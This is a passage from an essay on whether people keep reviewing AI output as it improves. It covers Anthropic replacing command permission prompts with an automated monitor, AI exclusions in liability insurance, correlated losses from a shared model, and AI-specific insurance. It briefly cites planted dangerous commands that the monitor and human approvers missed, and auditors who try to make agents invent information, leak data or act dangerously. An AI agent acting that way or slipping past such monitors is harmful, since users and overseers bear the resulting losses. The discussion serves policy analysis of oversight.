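For everyone else, the prompt worked like the translation agency's house rule. Anthropic could drop it without asking a legislature, a licensing board or an insurer, and did so once it judged its software at least as safe as a typical user. This supports the view that people stop reviewing work as AI improves, at least where no outsider requires a named person to sign off. The software missed 11% of the planted commands, but it only had to match the people it replaced, who had missed 86%. An engineer who caught as few errors as these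 testers would still have to seal the drawings, however good the software was.

The change also counts against the idea that companies keep a person in the process mainly to absorb blame. Each click gave Anthropic a record that the user had approved a command, and the company chose to do without most of those records. But it had little need for them, because makers of coding tools already disclaim responsibility for the results. The maker of the automated eye test accepted liability for misdiagnoses, whereas Anthropic's announcement doesn't offer to pay for damage that auto mode fails to prevent. Developers no longer check most commands, but they may still bear the loss when one goes wrong.

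Permission prompts carried so little formal accountability that we can't tell from their removal how long a legal duty would have preserved them. The closest comparison is in healthcare. Organisations that use Claude Code's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode, although their developers can switch to auto mode. They have the same software as everyone else, so if they keep the prompts for long, it is more likely because of legal duties or inertia than doubts about what auto mode can do.

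## Liability insurance and AI exclusions

The best-known AI exclusions apply whether or not anyone reviewed the AI's output, so a firm can't restore its cover by having someone sign off. If insurers instead covered AI errors only when a qualified person had checked the work, many firms would keep a reviewer to protect their cover, even where no law requires one.

### Two kinds of policy, both silent on AI

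An engineering firm's commercial general liability policy covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and copyright infringement in an advertisement. It would cover a claim from a visitor hit by a falling shelf. If the firm got a calculation wrong and a client had to pay for repairs, the client's claim would fall under the firm's professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes even when they cause only financial loss.

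Insurers wrote most liability policies without AI in mind, so the wording neither includes nor excludes it. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025) argue that under a general liability policy AI is "just another cause of loss". By the same reasoning, a professional liability policy should cover an engineer who fails to notice a program's error, just as it would if a junior colleague had made the error.

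Silent cover worries insurers because they have not charged for the risk. They normally set premiums from records of past claims, but few exist for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from a Washington think tank, cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Most answers were based on opinion rather than data, and insurers often did not know whether their customers used AI.

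A single AI fault can also cause many losses, and it may be unclear whether they count as one claim or several. Suppose an accounting firm's AI tool makes the same tax error for 200 clients, costing each $50,000. The firm's policy pays up to $1 million per claim, after the firm has paid the first $25,000 of each. If the $10 million loss counts as one claim, the insurer pays $1 million and the firm pays $9 million. If it counts as 200 claims and the policy has no overall cap, the insurer and the firm pay $5 million each. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, summarising a report on professional liability by the Lloyd's Market Association, warn that repeated AI errors could cause disputes over how to count claims.

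### What the exclusions remove

Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley had already written a broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute".

| Exclusion | Policy it changes | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
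| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Professional, directors' and officers', and fiduciary liability | Any claim based on the actual or alleged use of AI |

The Verisk forms, reproduced in PropertyCasualty360 (2025), each exclude claims "arising out of" a system that is "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". That definition clearly includes a chatbot or a drafting tool, but it is less clear whether it includes software that only marks a suspicious spot on a scan. Berkley's definition more clearly includes such software, because it applies to any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions.

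None of the Verisk forms makes an exception for work that a person has reviewed. Suppose a contractor uses AI to choose the bolts for a balcony, an engineer checks the choice and misses the mistake, and the balcony falls. The contractor could argue that the injuries arose from the engineer's negligence, not the AI. But Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, notes that courts read "arising out of" broadly, to require only some causal connection. They also interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, so the contractor might still win. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) said in July that there was no leading case yet.

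That argument is much harder to make under Berkley's wording. According to Insurance Journal, the wording also excludes claims about the policyholder's AI procedures, any breach of a duty concerning the use of AI, and a failure to identify content that a third party made with AI. An auditor who missed a client's AI-forged invoices could therefore lose cover without having used AI.

Exclusions like these could weaken the case for keeping a person to take the blame. In the translation example, the agency kept its translator only because the signature shifted $9 of expected loss per document away from the agency. If the translator's insurer excluded AI errors and the translator had few assets, the agency could recover much less and would have little reason to pay for the signature. The agency would still want a check that caught enough errors to pay for itself, because it would now bear more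 of the losses.

### Filed, approved and in use

American insurers generally have to file a new policy form with state regulators before using it. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of those, 2,369 were in force. Most concerned general liability and related policies, but some concerned professional liability.

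These records count filings, not policies. An insurer that files one form in 40 states can create 40 records without selling any policy that contains it, but it can also attach one approved form to thousands of policies. The number of affected policies could therefore be far lower or far higher than 2,369, and the headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, goes further than the data support.

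Regulators have rarely objected to AI exclusions. CSIS cites a report from April that they had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, gives a lower figure from Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings. Insuraviews found that regulators had approved just over 41% of filings and refused less than 1%, which suggests that most of the rest were still awaiting a decision.

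Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. Big I calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters may apply only to riskier customers, or never. AIG filed an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

Some insurers exclude AI-related claims. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes an actual policy that excludes any claim "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the policyholder. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence about AI risk, said in November that many companies had lost cover (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions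 Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Nobody appears to have published a count of how many policies exclude AI.

Competition may limit how far AI exclusions spread, since customers can ask for narrower ones or go to another insurer. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

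### A thousand firms and one model

Insurers are especially afraid that one faulty model could harm many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI error. The insurer should expect to pay $10 million a year, whether or not the errors are connected.

If the errors are independent, the yearly total will usually be close to that average. Its standard deviation, which measures how widely it varies, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million, or about $3.1 million. An insurer with $20 million available could pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years.

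If all the firms use one model that fails for everyone or for no one, the standard deviation of the insurer's annual payout is about $99.5 million. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other, when $20 million would cover only two cents of each dollar claimed.

Real portfolios fall between these extremes, because firms use different models for different tasks. But the research on AI code reviewers suggests that models from different companies can share errors. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

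Human review could reduce this risk, depending on whether reviewers at different firms miss the same errors. If each firm's reviewer catches 90% of errors and their misses are independent, a failure of the shared model will harm about 100 firms instead of 1,000. But the reviewers may all find the same error convincing. If there is a 90% chance that they all catch it and a 10% chance that they all miss it, the average loss is the same as with independent misses, but the insurer could still owe $1 billion.

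| | Expected yearly total | Standard deviation | Total when the shared model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors, no reviewers | $10 million | $3.1 million | Not applicable |
| Shared model, no reviewers | $10 million | $99.5 million | $1 billion |
| Shared model, reviewers miss errors independently | $1 million | $10 million | About $100 million |
| Shared model, reviewers all miss the same errors | $1 million | $31.6 million | Nothing or $1 billion |

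The 90% figure also assumes that reviewers catch the model's failures as often as they catch other errors. In Anthropic's permission-prompt study, people refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the software had missed. At that rate, independent reviewers would reduce the $1 billion loss only to about $950 million. Reviewers protect the insurer much better if they can spot the kinds of error that the model misses.

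Reviewers could also help by reporting the fault. Even if only 5% noticed it, that would be about 50 of the thousand, and a quick report to the model's maker might protect firms not yet harmed. The firms or their insurers would need a way to share reports, and the damage would have to happen slowly enough for a warning to help.

### Insurers' questions about human review

Policy terms that require human review are hard to find, but there is much better evidence that insurers ask about it. At a Lloyd's Market Association forum on policy wordings in April, a lawyer proposed questions for the form businesses fill in to apply for insurance. The first was "Who would be checking the output and what are their qualifications?" (Hopkins, 2026, *AI and Policy Wordings*).

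*Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, suggests that insurers ask law firms about their protocols for human review of all AI-generated legal work. Francis-Pike and colleagues report that underwriters are beginning to send questionnaires that cover human-in-the-loop procedures. CSIS reports that underwriters at the insurer Beazley already ask about AI governance as a condition of cover.

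An insurer's question about review can have much the same effect as a policy condition requiring it. If a firm tells its insurer that a licensed engineer checks every AI calculation and then stops the checks, the insurer may be able to reduce or refuse payment on a later claim because the firm misdescribed the risk. The firm therefore has a reason to keep the engineer even if the policy doesn't mention review.

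Human review may also help a firm whose policy does not yet mention AI. Francis-Pike and colleagues say an underwriter may cover a professional's failure to notice a model's error, but not a fault in the firm's own software. Crawford warns that an insurer might refuse to pay a professional who relied on unchecked AI output, by arguing that no "professional service" took place. If courts accepted these arguments, an uninsured software failure would become an insured human mistake when a person had reviewed the output. This would give firms a strong reason to keep a reviewer, but it would reward them more for involving a person than for catching errors.

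Some insurers may be writing exceptions for supervised AI. *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O*, a press release on the site of the broadcaster WBOC, describes such an exception as the most common result when design firms negotiate over an AI exclusion, but a press release is weak evidence about the whole market. Speakers in the webinar that Big I summarises only predicted that insurers would start to exempt AI use that the customer discloses and an auditor can check.

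Insurers seem more willing to require human review in their own offices. In the Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA Survey on AI Risk Management* (2026), more than 60% of respondents said they require people to review AI-generated outputs or decisions.

An insurer also learns little about how well review works by asking who does it and what qualifications they hold. Suppose two firms would each lose $50,000 a year to AI errors without review. If one firm's reviewers catch 80% of those losses and the other's equally qualified reviewers catch 20%, the first still loses $10,000 and the second $40,000. An insurer that asked what share of planted errors each firm's reviewers catch could charge the firms different premiums, which would give them a financial reason to measure it.

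### Policies that cover AI

A few insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI, and some judge the risk by testing the AI instead of asking about the person who reviews it. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays when a system performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells insurance for AI agents that is tied to its own standard, AIUC-1. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes independent auditors who try to make an agent invent information, leak data or act dangerously. The price of cover is meant to reflect the results. According to CSIS, outside testers repeat the evaluation every quarter, and cover is limited to $50 million per customer. AIUC's policyholders include the voice-generation company ElevenLabs.

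Armilla's policies cover poor performance, invented or inaccurate output, and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer. Two Lloyd's insurers, Chaucer and Axis Capital, back the policies. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, covers a wider range of harm from generative AI, including financial loss, defamation, bodily injury, property damage and leaks of protected information.

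Testudo made its cover easy to buy by promising not to conduct intrusive audits, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Testudo does not yet insure companies that sell generative AI or adapt a foundation model into their own product. AXA XL's AI extension to a cyber policy, by contrast, covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not companies that use a service such as ChatGPT. A business could therefore buy AI insurance that doesn't cover the way the business uses AI.

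The caps protect the insurer from one very large claim, but not from a fault that many customers share. Twenty policyholders with $50 million limits could together claim $1 billion. To limit this risk, an insurer would also have to track which models its customers use and restrict how many rely on the same one.

Explicit cover lets a firm remove a reviewer without bearing the whole risk. The makers of the automated eye test and Utah's prescription chatbot both obtained malpractice insurance for their systems. But most policies of this kind are too recent to show whether insurers will pay large claims without a dispute, or whether they will keep offering cover after a bad year.

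### Whether losing cover slows adoption

CSIS argues that the insurers' retreat will slow AI adoption, because many businesses can't do what they can't insure. It compares this to 2012, when the US and its European allies cut Iran's oil exports by denying insurance to the tankers. Ports would not admit uninsured tankers, so shipowners stopped carrying the oil. Similarly, many companies won't hire a supplier without proof of insurance.

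The paper also argues that insurers usually make new technologies safer by attaching conditions to cover. American fire insurers, for example, founded the association that still writes the main fire codes. But most insurers are excluding AI risks instead of covering them in return for safety measures. CSIS says this is mainly because insurers can't see how their customers use AI. It proposes a national database of AI incidents, licensed organisations to verify AI systems, and a government backstop for catastrophic losses. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the verification proposal, sponsored the research.

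Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow, as it did for cyber risks. CSIS accepts that recent products give this view some support, but fears that the market will take too long to develop; the cyber market took about 20 years.

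Even a mature market for AI insurance might not make AI safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied cyber insurance and concluded that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover without requiring much security. Their finding suggests that insurers might also sell AI cover without requiring effective human review.

Companies have so far kept adopting AI while insurance cover for it has become less certain. In a survey cited by Rosanes, the share of commercial contractors reporting a measurable business effect from AI rose from 17% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, while insurers' filings for AI exclusions went from none to thousands. Among insurers that must file their policy forms with states, Trades Coverage found no standalone policy in its count that would replace the cover contractors lose. Kenneally told Hinton that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies.

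These figures don't refute CSIS's argument, because many of those contractors probably still have silent cover and others may not know that they have lost it, so they haven't yet had to choose between AI and insurance. The effect should be strongest for work that a business can't get without proof of insurance. The broker Gallagher, in *What construction companies should know*, warns that CG 40 47 could affect whether a construction company meets the terms of its contracts or qualifies to bid.

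AI developers provide better evidence that businesses will knowingly go without enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, while facing claims that could run into billions. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. But both companies can raise far more money than a small engineering firm can.

Developers also pass much of the remaining risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although it separately protects customers against some copyright claims. A firm that pays OpenAI $20,000 a year and suffers a $1 million loss could usually recover no more than $20,000 from the company. If the firm's own insurer excludes AI, the firm bears the other $980,000. Evidence that exclusions leave users with more of the loss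 is therefore stronger than evidence that they slow adoption.

### Moving losses back to the maker

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive shifts some of these losses to software makers. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person can claim compensation from the maker without proving that the maker was careless. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

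Suppose software wrongly clears a mammogram and a woman's cancer goes untreated. One missed cancer wouldn't by itself prove that the software was defective, since even a good system misses some. If it had missed far more than it should have, she could claim from the maker. The maker could not limit what it owed her by contract, or reduce her compensation because a radiologist had carelessly approved the result, though it might recover part of the money from the radiologist. This makes it harder for a maker to shift the blame for its software's failures onto the human reviewer.

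The directive also gives makers a stronger reason to buy insurance. American exclusions such as CG 35 08 remove cover for product injury claims, the kind that the European rules make easier to bring. A maker with a similar exclusion in its policy would have to pay such claims itself or find specialist cover.

The revision may change little in practice. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, argues that it keeps the limitations that made the original 1985 directive largely ineffective. The original produced few cases and even fewer successful claims. The European Commission also withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025, leaving many other claims to national law.

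The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. It could matter a great deal for medical software and for engineering programs whose errors injure people. But an investor who loses money because an AI tool missed a false entry in a company's accounts can't use the directive to claim from the tool's maker. Any claim against the auditors would depend on national law, and their insurance policy might exclude it.
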